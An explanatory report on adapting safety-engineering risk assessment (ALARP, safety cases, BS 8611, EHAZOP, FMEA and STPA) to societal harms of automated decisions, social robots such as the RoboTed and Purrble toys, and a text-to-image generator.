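# Reducing the Societal Harms of Automated Decisions and Learning Systems: Risk Assessment, Mitigation and Ethical Assurance

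## Hazard, harm, severity and assurance: the ideas the cases use

Safety engineering identifies how a machine or process could hurt people and reduces that danger to a level society will accept. Its methods developed around reactors, chemical works and oil platforms. Public bodies and companies now use software to help decide who receives a benefit, what a driver pays for insurance and which posts a person sees. These decisions can lead to discrimination, money wrongly withheld, loss of control over one's own affairs and damage to public debate, and most of these harms are not physical. Researchers and regulators have tried to apply the methods of safety engineering to them, starting from a few ideas about hazards, harms and evidence.

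### Automated decisions and learning systems

Automated decision-making means using technology to reach a decision about a person, with little or no human judgement of the individual case. The legal sense in the UK is narrower. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, limits the term to significant decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. In one of its examples, a car insurer's software scans drivers' social media posts for words, phrases and sentiment, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", and sets each premium from the resulting score.

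A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. A social media feed, for example, learns from past behaviour what a user is likely to look at next, but it makes no decision about the user in the legal sense. Many systems both learn and make automated decisions, but automated decisions do not require learning, as when an office automatically turns down anyone with savings above a fixed limit.

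How common automated decision-making is depends on how it is defined. According to ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, though the figure for large firms was 10%. Many organisations keep a person in the process and so call their systems "decision support". By November 2025, a public register of algorithmic tools in UK government listed more than 100 systems, including tools for scoring the risk of benefit claims and for chasing child maintenance.

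### The risk process

Much of the engineers' vocabulary appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and in software it helps to think of one as a condition or system state that can lead to harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period and population. Risk is the combination of the two. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, as Douglas, Lacey and Howard point out in *Ethical risk for AI* (2025).

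*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for new staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses water on a staircase as a stock example of a hazard. An assessor begins with who uses the stairs, including people the designer may not have had in mind, such as small children, and how they use them, including predictable misuse such as running. The assessor then lists the hazards, which are the water and anything else about the staircase that could hurt someone between its installation and its demolition. For each hazard, the assessor estimates the severity of the harm (a bruise, a broken hip) and its likelihood. For the water, the likelihood depends on how many people are exposed, how often one of them slips, and whether a person who slips can grab a rail.

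The assessor then compares the risk with what is tolerable. If the risk is too high, somebody has to change the staircase or its use, and the assessor estimates the risk again. A change that lowers a risk is called a mitigation. The process repeats until the residual risk, the part that remains after mitigation, is tolerable, though still above zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise writers to avoid the word "safe" where a reader could take it as a promise, and so to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

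Engineers often calculate risk as likelihood times severity. This makes risks easy to rank but hides differences between them. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing £1 million both have an expected loss of £10, yet few people would treat them as the same risk. Estimates of likelihood and severity can also be unreliable, and *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives two reasons why they are less reliable for learning systems. Developers often cannot specify exactly what the software should do, so it is unclear what would count as a failure. They also often cannot explain how it arrives at an output, which makes it hard to predict how often it will produce a hazardous one.

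### What counts as tolerable

Deciding which risks are tolerable is a judgement about values that measurement cannot settle. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. British regulators distinguish between the two. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a tolerable risk is one that society will live with to gain some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly. Individuals may still object to having it imposed on them.

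HSE divides risks into three regions. It regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are so small that it would not usually ask for them to be reduced further, and the tolerable region is in between. The upper limit of the tolerable region is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A yearly risk of death below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people at once is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

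HSE calls these figures guidelines and remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and public concern usually decides the matter first. The figures cover only a narrow class of harm. There is no corresponding figure for how many people a benefits office may wrongly accuse of fraud in a year, and HSE's figures are no help in setting one.

Inside the tolerable region, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment of the English Court of Appeal. Whoever is responsible for the risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million is obviously disproportionate if it saves five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevents an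 explosion that could kill 150 people.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead only if its benefit *B* exceeds its cost *C*. Under ALARP, it goes ahead unless *C* exceeds *d* × *B*, where *d* is a factor greater than one that may grow with the size of the risk. A safeguard that costs £150,000 and prevents £100,000 worth of harm fails the ordinary test but may still be compulsory under ALARP. HSE sets no general value for *d* and says that no simple formula exists.

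In practice, inspectors usually compare what a firm does with recognised good practice instead of calculating whether the risk justifies the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Regulators, employers and unions have worked out that good practice over years. A new technology may have none, so the assessor has to weigh risk against sacrifice directly. HSE likens this to comparing apples and pears, and converts risk and sacrifice into money where it must. Money is an awkward measure even of a broken hip, and it is much harder to defend as a measure of an unfounded accusation or a misled voter.

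### Which mitigation comes first

Mitigations have an order of preference. The best is to design the hazard out, which on the staircase means fixing the leak. If that is not reasonably possible, the next best is a guard or protective device, such as a handrail or a grip strip on each step. The last choice is information, such as a "wet floor" sign, a training session or an instruction leaflet. ISO/IEC justify this order from experience. Protection built into the design tends to keep working, but even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. A warning is therefore never an acceptable substitute for a feasible design change or guard.

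The same order applies fairly easily to a benefits system. Designing the hazard out could mean dropping a data field that stands in for ethnic origin, or never letting software refuse a claim by itself. A guard could be a caseworker who must confirm each refusal before it takes effect. Staff training and a letter that tells claimants how to appeal come last. Organisations rely heavily on the human check. The ICO cites survey figures in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. But a caseworker who confirms nearly everything has failed as a guard, and the survey figures don't measure how many errors the checking catches.

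Mitigations can also cause harm. ISO/IEC warn against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one, and Habli extends the warning to safety measures that unjustly restrict people's freedom or deepen existing inequalities. An office that demands three more documents from every claimant may stop some fraud but also deter people who are entitled to the money from claiming it.

### The safety case

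Once the assessor has judged the residual risk, somebody has to persuade a regulator, a customer or the public that the judgement is sound. Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and many industries provide it through a safety case. *Safety Case*, a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard, describes this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for one use in one environment therefore does not establish that the system is safe in another. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. An ethics assurance case uses the same form to argue that a system's use is ethically acceptable.

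### Harms that are not physical

ISO/IEC define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A software error that stops someone's rent money causes none of these, at least not directly. Habli reports that safety engineers traditionally considered only physical damage and added psychological health more recently. He leaves open whether discrimination or misinformation belongs under "AI safety" or the wider heading of responsible AI, but wants assessors to consider such harms systematically either way.

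An assessor needs some idea of which harms to look for in order to search systematically. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five kinds. The examples below are theirs.

| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Withholding resources or opportunities from groups that are already at a disadvantage | Systems that wrongly deny people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants or mortgages |
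| Representational | Output that demeans or stereotypes a social group, or leaves it out | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups than for others | Speech recognition with a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to a person's control, privacy or well-being | A woman who had left a controlling partner finds that a second person is using the app connected to her car |
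| Social-system | Damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Bots that create an illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

"Societal harm" is non-physical harm that falls on groups or institutions, or on many individuals through a shared system. Any of the five kinds can take that form, so the term is broader than the table's last row. The kinds also occur together. Shelby and colleagues found more than one in about 80% of the articles, and a wrongful refusal of benefit can easily be an allocative harm that also damages the claimant's sleep and health.

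The social-system row is the hardest to fit into the risk process. An assessor looks for an event, such as the slip on the stairs, and estimates how often it will happen. Harms to public debate or to trust in institutions often have no such event; they build up from many small effects, none alarming on its own. Severity is hard to rate throughout the table, because a scale that runs from bruise to death has no place for a lost right. The taxonomy's makers acknowledge that it has gaps and rests on academic work with a largely Eurocentric outlook. They also worry that any ready-made list may stop practitioners from imagining other harms.

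### Harm and wrong

Douglas and colleagues distinguish a harm, which sets back someone's interests, from a wrong, which is a breach of what one person owes another. In their example, a driver who races through a town and hits nobody has not necessarily harmed anyone, but has wronged the people on the pavement by ignoring their claim not to have their lives put at risk. A harm can also occur without a wrong. Habli mentions the surgeon's incision, which is an intended physical harm but can be justified by the expected benefit. A patient who consented to it has no grounds to complain of being wronged.

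The ethicist Reid Blackman objects to counting every breach of a right as an injury to psychological or social well-being, because this hides exactly the cases where harm and wrong do not overlap. Douglas and colleagues report his objection when they consider this way of treating wrongs as harms, which would require no changes to the risk process. The objection seems right for automated decisions. Suppose an agency secretly uses ethnic origin to choose which claims to investigate. It wrongs everyone it treats this way, including those who receive their money on time and never find out. There is no likelihood to estimate, because the wrong is certain from the first day, and making the software more accurate does not remove it.

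Reckless driving also shows that the person who chooses a risk may not be the only one who bears it. Douglas and colleagues describe arrangements in which one party makes the decision and takes the benefit while another is exposed to the danger. This closely describes a benefits agency that automates refusals to save money while claimants suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Physical safety regulation takes some account of this difference, since HSE's limit for people who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. But a stricter limit only restricts how much risk can be imposed on those people, without giving them a say in the decision.

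### Twenty thousand refusals

When one system handles every case, even a low error rate can harm many people. If an agency receives 2 million claims a year, one per person, and its software wrongly refuses 1% of them, 20,000 people are affected. The harm can seem small in a performance report, where the same result appears as 99% of claimants avoiding wrongful refusal.

Now suppose that all 20,000 wrongly refused claimants belong to a minority that makes up 5% of claimants, or 100,000 people. One in five of the minority is wrongly refused and nobody else is, so the 1% average describes neither group. A group's error rate is the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of the errors and divided by its share of the claimants; here, 1% × 100% ÷ 5% = 20%. If only half of the errors fall on the minority, its error rate is 10%, which is 19 times everyone else's rate of about 0.5%, and the average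 is still 1%.

Safety regulators have had the same problem with physical harm. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population, well within the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk than the average suggested. HSE took enforcement action because of public concern, despite the low average risk.

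The invented case also shows that errors cannot be assumed to be independent. If wrongful refusals occurred independently, each with a probability of 1%, the minority would suffer about 1,000 a year, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than about 60. A count of 20,000 must have a common cause, perhaps matching software that cannot handle a form of surname that a fifth of the minority has and nobody else does. ICO warns that errors in automated processes can scale quickly for this sort of reason.

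When errors share a cause, a person wrongly refused once is more likely to be refused again. If errors are independent, a claimant who reapplies has a 1% chance of a second wrongful refusal, so only one person in 10,000 would be wrongly refused twice in a row. With the surname fault, second and third refusals are close to certain. Human caseworkers are not fully independent either, since they share a rulebook and sometimes a prejudice, but a claimant can at least hope for a different caseworker next time. A shared cause may also make the harm more severe, because when the refusals fall within one community, relatives who might have lent money for the rent may have been refused too.

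A single correction can end all 20,000 refusals at once, but someone has to find the fault first. An auditor who draws 500 claims at random should expect about five wrongful refusals, all among the roughly 25 claims from the minority. The auditor can check for that pattern only with some way to tell which claims came from the minority.

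## A robot toy assessed for ethical hazards

Assessors can only rate harms that somebody has thought of, and they often look for harms by starting from a list. In April 2016 BSI, Britain's national standards body, published such a list for robots as part of BS 8611, a guide to their ethical design and use. Engineers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers helped write it, according to BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) describe BS 8611 as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics and use it to assess an imaginary toy.

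### The standard

BS 8611 adapts the vocabulary of safety engineering. In the standard, an ethical harm is something that would probably damage psychological, social or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm", which depends on the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". Because this definition applies "severity" to the exposure rather than the harm, an assessor could take the word to mean either how bad the harm would be or how intense the contact with the robot is.

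The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, infringements of privacy and loss of employment. Each hazard has a risk, a mitigation and a way to check the mitigation. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) includes one of these entries. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate trust in a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The mitigation is to build in a model of appropriate control, and the checks are software verification and expert guidance.

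Much of the rest comes from safety practice. Designers should make ethical risks as low as reasonably practicable, first through "inherently ethical design" and then through safeguards. A robot should also pose no more ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing. This benchmark could work for a machine that hands out pills, but a toy that listens to a child all day has no obvious human counterpart. Two identical robots that learn may come to behave differently, so designers and operators need a way to identify the changes in each. All of this is guidance, and a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

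A new edition replaced the first in March 2023. BSI (2023) lists changes to the table of hazards, the clause on ethical guidelines and measures, and the clause on verification and validation, along with corrections and renumbering. New types of robot had emerged since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards, according to BSI's page about the revision project, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. BSI also warns there that the mitigations in the standard may not be enough in every scenario. The scope changed from "the design and application of robots", in the wording on the standards website StandICT.eu, to their whole lifecycle.

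### RoboTed

Winfield and Winkle, two roboticists in Bristol, used the 2016 edition to assess RoboTed, a smart teddy bear modelled on a robot bear in the 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* but closer to what engineers could build in 2020. RoboTed recognises its owner's face and name, responds to hugs and tickles, sings songs, and tells stories that the child can interrupt with questions. Parents elsewhere can watch, listen and speak through its child-minder function. Its eyes are cameras, its motorised limbs let it shuffle and crawl, and it connects over WiFi to a chatbot in the cloud.

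The assessment covers 13 hazards, sorted into physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental risks. Eight of them are below, in shortened form.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery overheating | A defective battery or charger overheats or even catches fire | Medium | Use ordinary rechargeable batteries instead of lithium-ion ones |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | Explore a function in which RoboTed "needs to sleep now" |
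| Deception | The child believes that RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when child-minder mode is on, and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Over-trust by the parents | The parents come to rely on the child-minder function | High | Remove the function |
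| Uncanny valley (unease at something almost lifelike) | The child becomes afraid of the robot | Low | Use a cartoon voice and involve children in early trials |
| Weak security | Hackers gain access to the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Unrecyclability | Old robots end up in landfill | Medium | Design the parts and materials for recycling |

The child-minder function causes two of these hazards. A child may think she is alone with the bear when her parents are listening, and tell it something she would never tell them. She may also think they are listening when nobody is, and confide something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to raise face to face. A clear signal of whether the parents are listening deals with both situations, so Winfield and Winkle respond to this hazard by modifying the function rather than removing it.

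A signal to the child does not address the risk that parents will leave her in the toy's care. Better engineering doesn't either, because a sharper camera and a more reliable connection would give parents more reason to depend on the bear. Winfield and Winkle judge the risk and its consequences to be so great that the function should be removed, which in the safety engineer's order of preference is designing the hazard out. They don't consider a lesser measure, such as a time limit, or weigh what parents would lose. Some parents would use the function to check on a child from the next room, and an ALARP argument would have to count that loss as part of the sacrifice.

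Removing the function also makes the signal unnecessary, since there is no longer a second mode to confuse the child. But the bear still needs its cameras and internet connection to recognise faces and hold a conversation, so a hacker could still watch the child even though the parents no longer can.

Some of the other mitigations conflict with each other. If a bear announces that it "needs to sleep now", the child may play for less time but also come to think that it gets tired, which is close to the deception that Winfield and Winkle want to prevent by restricting the chatbot's language. Mitigating a lack of transparency, a hazard not shown above, also creates a privacy risk. Without a record of what RoboTed did, nobody could properly investigate an accident, so the toy would carry an "ethical black box", a data recorder like the ones in aircraft. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020),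 in *Robot Accident Investigation*, expect such a recorder in an advanced social robot to store sampled camera images and sound, which in a toy would mean recording the child. RoboTed's recorder would keep only the last few hours and store them locally, which limits the privacy risk but does not remove it.

### One level for each hazard

Each hazard is rated High, Medium or Low, with no separate rating for severity. Winfield and Winkle introduce this rating as the likelihood of the risk occurring, although the notes under their tables call it "risk level". Tripping over the bear and an overheating battery are both Medium, so if the rating is a likelihood, the table does not distinguish a stumble from a possible house fire. The High rating for the missing data recorder is hard to interpret as a likelihood, because a bear built without a recorder is certain to have no record, and the uncertainty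 is about whether anyone will need one.

Four of the 13 hazards are rated High, but only one leads to the removal of a function. The measures for the others are a signal, encryption and a data recorder, and the rating alone is not enough to explain the difference. Severity did affect the decision about the child-minder function, through the remark about its consequences, but an assessor who copied the table's format could easily leave severity out. The table also gives no risk level after mitigation, so a manufacturer could carry out every measure in it without learning whether the residual risk was tolerable.

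Separate scales for severity would have been hard to fill in. Winfield and Winkle point out that hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures, and that psychological risks may differ between cultures. They advise design teams to consult potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with help from psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. RoboTed is hypothetical, so its mitigations have not been tested with children.

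*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the exercise with a real toy, Purrble, a small plush creature that helps children manage their emotions. Its heartbeat races when it is "anxious" and slows as the child strokes it. The software does little more than keep a count, adding one point for a touch on the back and subtracting 20 when the toy is turned upside down. Purrble has no camera, microphone or network connection, and the assessment found no privacy or security risks.

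Several of the toy's psychological risks come from its place in a family or classroom. Other children may take a Purrble as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. A child may become so dependent on the toy that a flat battery causes the anxiety the toy was supposed to relieve. Winfield and colleagues say that such indirect risks are hard to identify from BS 8611 alone, and credit the discovery of these risks to a team with experience in fields from psychology to human-centred computing.

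Some of Purrble's risks were also hard to rate with a single level. The risk that the toy disturbs family relationships is rated "L/M/H" (low, medium or high) because it depends on the home, for example whether it is settled or has a newly fostered child. An average over all homes would hide the few where the toy does damage, just as an average refusal rate hides a badly treated minority. Other ratings depend on sales. The risk that families use Purrble as a quick fix is low to medium and may rise with the number of users, even though neither the toy nor any one child has changed.

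### Looking beyond the list

BS 8611 did not contain all of RoboTed's hazards, so Winfield and Winkle added five, including weak security and the uncanny valley. More worryingly, a list may direct attention towards what is already on it. The paper that introduced the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms raises the same concern about its own taxonomy.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, offer some evidence that lists of values influence assessors. Students in Vienna assessed a system for tracking the location of older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group had not read the list but visited the shop and talked to customers. This group concluded that the system's most important value was helpfulness, since older customers wanted staff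 to come quickly and cared less about privacy if they got that service. However, the groups differed in two ways, so the visit alone could explain what the second group found.

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, therefore starts with questions to the people a system may affect. What good and bad effects would the system have if it were used at scale? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which principles does the project team consider too important to give up? Students who used this approach for a Viennese telemedicine start-up identified 54 possible violations of values and 63 benefits. RoboTed's tables have no column for benefits, so asking these questions might have led to some discussion of the child-minder function's benefits.

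EHAZOP (Ethical Hazard and Operability) is based on HAZOP, a method in which safety engineers take one part of a plant at a time and use guide words to ask how it could depart from the design, for example through MORE flow in a pipe or flow in REVERSE. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) describes EHAZOP. A group combines a guide word with a function of the robot, a part of its physical design, or its degree of autonomy to form a question such as "What if the robot did MORE of this than the user expects?" or "What if it did the OPPOSITE?" The group then discusses which ethical hazards could follow.

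The assessment compares the robot's behaviour with the user's expectations, whereas HAZOP compares a system's behaviour with its design. Menon and Rainer use expectations because, they argue, a perceived bias can itself be an ethical harm, whether or not the robot is biased. One drawback is that someone who already expects a robot to watch them constantly will not notice a departure from their expectations when it does, though the watching may still wrong them. There are seven guide words in the first report, eight in the 2025 paper and ten on the website Stories and Computing.

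The first workshop took place at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House and concerned Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. The five participants, who also wrote the paper, had backgrounds in architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. They assumed that Ari would remind the user to take medication, offer to set up a video call with a relative if the user seemed lonely, and suggest stretching exercises after a period without movement.

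For the video calls, the group identified seven hazards using MORE. In one scenario, Ari watches the user's face more closely than the user realises, which raises the hazards of lost privacy and missing consent. In another, Ari wrongly concludes that the user is unhappy, and the user trusts the robot enough to doubt their own feelings, which the group called "erosion of confidence". Using OPPOSITE, they noticed that some cultures value periods of seclusion, when an offer of company would be unwelcome. They also identified "lack of associative control", meaning that the user may come to connect socialising with feeling bad because Ari offers company as a remedy for a bad mood. Erosion of confidence and lack of associative control were the two hazards that the group did not find in the 2023 edition of BS 8611.

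The workshop recorded 21 entries but only about a dozen different hazards, because some were repeated. Loss of privacy, for example, appears once for the video calls and once for the exercises. The group ran out of time before it could analyse the medication reminder, for which LATE and NEVER seem the obvious words to try. The group's results come only from MORE, LESS and OPPOSITE.

It is unclear how much the guide words contributed, because no comparable group examined Ari with another method. The participants thought that three of the seven hazards from MORE would probably have gone unnoticed without EHAZOP. But BS 8611 already listed two of these, robot addiction and dehumanisation, so an assessor using the standard would at least have seen them named. The participants had also developed the method they were judging, which Menon and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced bias. They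 call the workshop a proof of concept and leave comparison with other methods to future work. A second workshop, with school students, had taken place by 2025, but Menon and Rainer had not finished analysing it.

The figures on creativity come from a related method for improving fiction. Eleven people tried it in two workshops in Belfast, and 82% to 90% agreed that it helped them creatively. These results are encouraging about the experience of taking part in the discussions, but they don't measure how many ethical hazards a group would miss.

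### Three definitions of ethical risk

An assessor's findings also depend on how ethical risk is defined. BS 8611 defines it as the probability of harm to well-being. IEEE 7000 defines it as "a risk to ethical values". It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and an ethical value as one that supports judgements of right and wrong within a human culture. Douglas and colleagues quote both definitions of ethical risk and propose defining it for AI as the possibility that someone connected to a system will fail to meet an ethical responsibility towards someone else.

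A wrong that causes no harm shows how they differ. Suppose a technician at the company behind RoboTed's chatbot listens to a child confiding in the bear. The technician never shares or uses what the child said, and the family never finds out.

The ethical harm is hard to identify under BS 8611 because nobody's well-being has suffered. An assessor who considered the danger in advance could record the chance that the family would discover the listening and be upset. But then the company could lower the ethical risk by hiding the listening better, which cannot be right. The standard lists privacy infringement, but only as a potential source of harm. The assessor could define "well-being" so broadly that every breach of privacy damages it, but Blackman objects to equating wrongs with harms in this way. Douglas and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a definition that emphasises consequences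 and neglects what people owe one another.

IEEE 7000 does better if the project has identified privacy as a value, because the technician has violated that value whether or not anyone suffers. Customers in the fashion shop cared more about helpfulness than privacy, but IEEE 7000 also has organisations check their priorities against laws and human rights agreements, which would probably move privacy back up the ranking. A wrong that no participant mentions and no law or guideline covers could still be missed. The word "uncertainty" is also a problem, because if the company listened to every child as a matter of policy, the violation would be certain and, on a literal reading, there would be no risk to record.

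The definition from Douglas and colleagues applies most directly to the technician. The company has a responsibility to respect the child's confidences, and the possibility that its staff will fail to do so is an ethical risk even if no harm follows. Douglas and colleagues add that people are at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about a system and that person could fail them. This fits the child, since adults decide what the bear records and who can listen. Douglas and colleagues also assume that software has no moral responsibility. A complaint that "the bear deceived her" therefore has to become a complaint about the people who designed or sold the bear, who are also the ones who can change it.

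This definition requires agreement about who owes what to whom. Most people would condemn the technician, but they may disagree about parents who secretly listen through the child-minder function, and the answer may depend on whether the child is four or twelve. The definition also leaves out harms that are nobody's fault. For example, a child might trip over RoboTed and become afraid of it even though the designers and parents took every reasonable care. BS 8611 would count that fear as a psychological harm, so a team that adopted the responsibility-based definition would also need an ordinary safety assessment.

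The definition also does not rank failures by seriousness. A technician who listens once and a company that sells every recording have both failed the child, so an assessor deciding which to deal with first needs another way to compare them.

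## An image generator examined with two safety engineering methods

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), long established in the car and aerospace industries, gives each possible failure a number so that a team can decide which to deal with first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, assigns no numbers and examines how the parts of a system control one another. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both to a tool that generates pictures from written descriptions. They left the methods unchanged to see whether procedures developed for aircraft and nuclear plants would reveal social and ethical risks.

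Generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had only recently been released to the public, and digital artists were among their first users. The researchers held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, and interviewed eight people who had helped develop, evaluate or release such generators, for an hour each. They analysed three scopes: the preparation of training data, the combination of an image model with its filters in a finished product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. They carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each scope.

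### FMEA: a part fails

In an FMEA, analysts divide a system into parts, or a process into steps, and identify how each could fail. For the training data, the researchers took the steps from public documentation for Parti, an image model. The documentation lists six filters, which remove things like sensitive data, non-English text, and pictures that do not match their captions. One row of the analysis went roughly as follows, with each score on a scale of 1 to 10.

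1. Function: a filter should remove records that contain sensitive data.
2. Failure mode: it removes only some of them.
3. Effect: the generator may later reproduce sensitive data in its pictures. Severity: 9.
4. Cause: somebody set the filter's threshold wrongly. Occurrence, meaning how likely this is: 7.
5. Control: developers watch the generator's output for sensitive data. Detection: 5.
6. Risk priority number: 9 × 7 × 5 = 315.

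The team then proposes remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers. The detection score is easy to misread because it normally rises as failures get harder to detect, from 1 for a failure the team would certainly notice to 10 for one it would almost certainly miss.

FMEA assumes that harm begins when a part or step does not do its job. The researchers interpreted failure broadly, considering for each filter a complete loss of function, a partial loss, excessive removal, and unintended behaviour.

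### STPA: every part works, but control is inadequate

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once brought the ferries of Washington State to a standstill. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device worked as intended, so it disabled the cars parked on deck when the ferries moved, and they could not be unloaded until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer who asked how the device might fail would not have foreseen this problem.

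STPA treats such events as problems of control. A controller, which can be software, a person or an organisation, acts on something and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its next action using a model of the current situation, and that model can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As its legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and sent a signal that the computer treated as a landing. The computer shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h.

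The analysis has four steps.

1. Identify the losses that the people involved want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Consider how each control action could be unsafe. It may be missing when it is needed, or present when it causes a hazard. It may come too early, too late or out of order. It may also stop too soon or go on too long.
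4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, for example because feedback is missing or the controller's model is wrong.

The results become requirements for the design or the organisation. STPA does not estimate likelihood, so teams can use it when nobody has the data for an estimate, but it does not give them a ranking.

Rismani and colleagues derived six losses from what the artists, developers and evaluators said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list omits privacy and livelihood, although the researchers knew that artists were worried about their income and about companies training models on their work. They therefore had to treat harmful content in the training data as a hazard that could lead to a loss of accessibility, quality or reputation. No loss on the list covered the harm to a person whose private photograph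 ended up in the data. STPA can handle a loss of privacy if someone names it at the start, but the people in those photographs had not attended the workshops.

### What the two methods found

| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22 | 22 | Both methods: a filter for foreign words also removes new English words |
| Finished product | 14 | 16 | FMEA: a prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters. STPA: new filters are not ready when the product launches |
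| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 | FMEA: the artist picks a picture that could harm a particular audience. STPA: the client gives overly restrictive requirements |

Each method produced 47 entries. The match is a coincidence, and the totals are a poor measure of how thorough either method is because the researchers analysed only some of the control actions and some of the filmmaker's steps.

Of the 22 failure modes for the training data, 12 had clear social or ethical implications, and the other 10 concerned performance, such as picture quality. Performance failures can also cause social harm, as when a generator draws good pictures only for ideas from Western culture, which is a quality-of-service harm to everyone else.

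The most interesting discovery is probably a problem with the filter for foreign words. New English words often come from marginalised groups, and a filter that does not recognise them deletes the pictures and captions containing them. A generator trained on the remaining data may be unable to draw what those words describe, which makes it less useful to artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. A test of the finished generator might well have missed it unless the tester happened to try the right words.

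Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might give them to the product team too late to build the necessary filters. This could lead to all three hazards the researchers had identified for the training data: poor-quality material, harmful content and a lack of diversity. STPA also showed that, in the finished product, the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results from the filter that checked its pictures, so the team could keep setting the wrong limits without finding out.

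The FMEA nearly identified the problem of late requirements. It listed "no requirement to filter data for sensitive data" as a cause of one failure, but its steps were the filters themselves, so it had no row for the handover between the two teams. An FMEA that treated the handover as a step could have included lateness as a failure. The FMEA also left out the client's demands on the filmmaker, because it covered only the steps from entering a prompt to selecting a picture. Some of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how the researchers divided the work into steps. The lead author also led both analyses of every scope, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

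Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours for all six. A company about to release a product to the public can spare that time, although the analyst has to learn the methods first. Thomas estimates that proper training in STPA takes about 40 hours. Four of the researchers had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience of safety engineering. They call their work a proof of concept.

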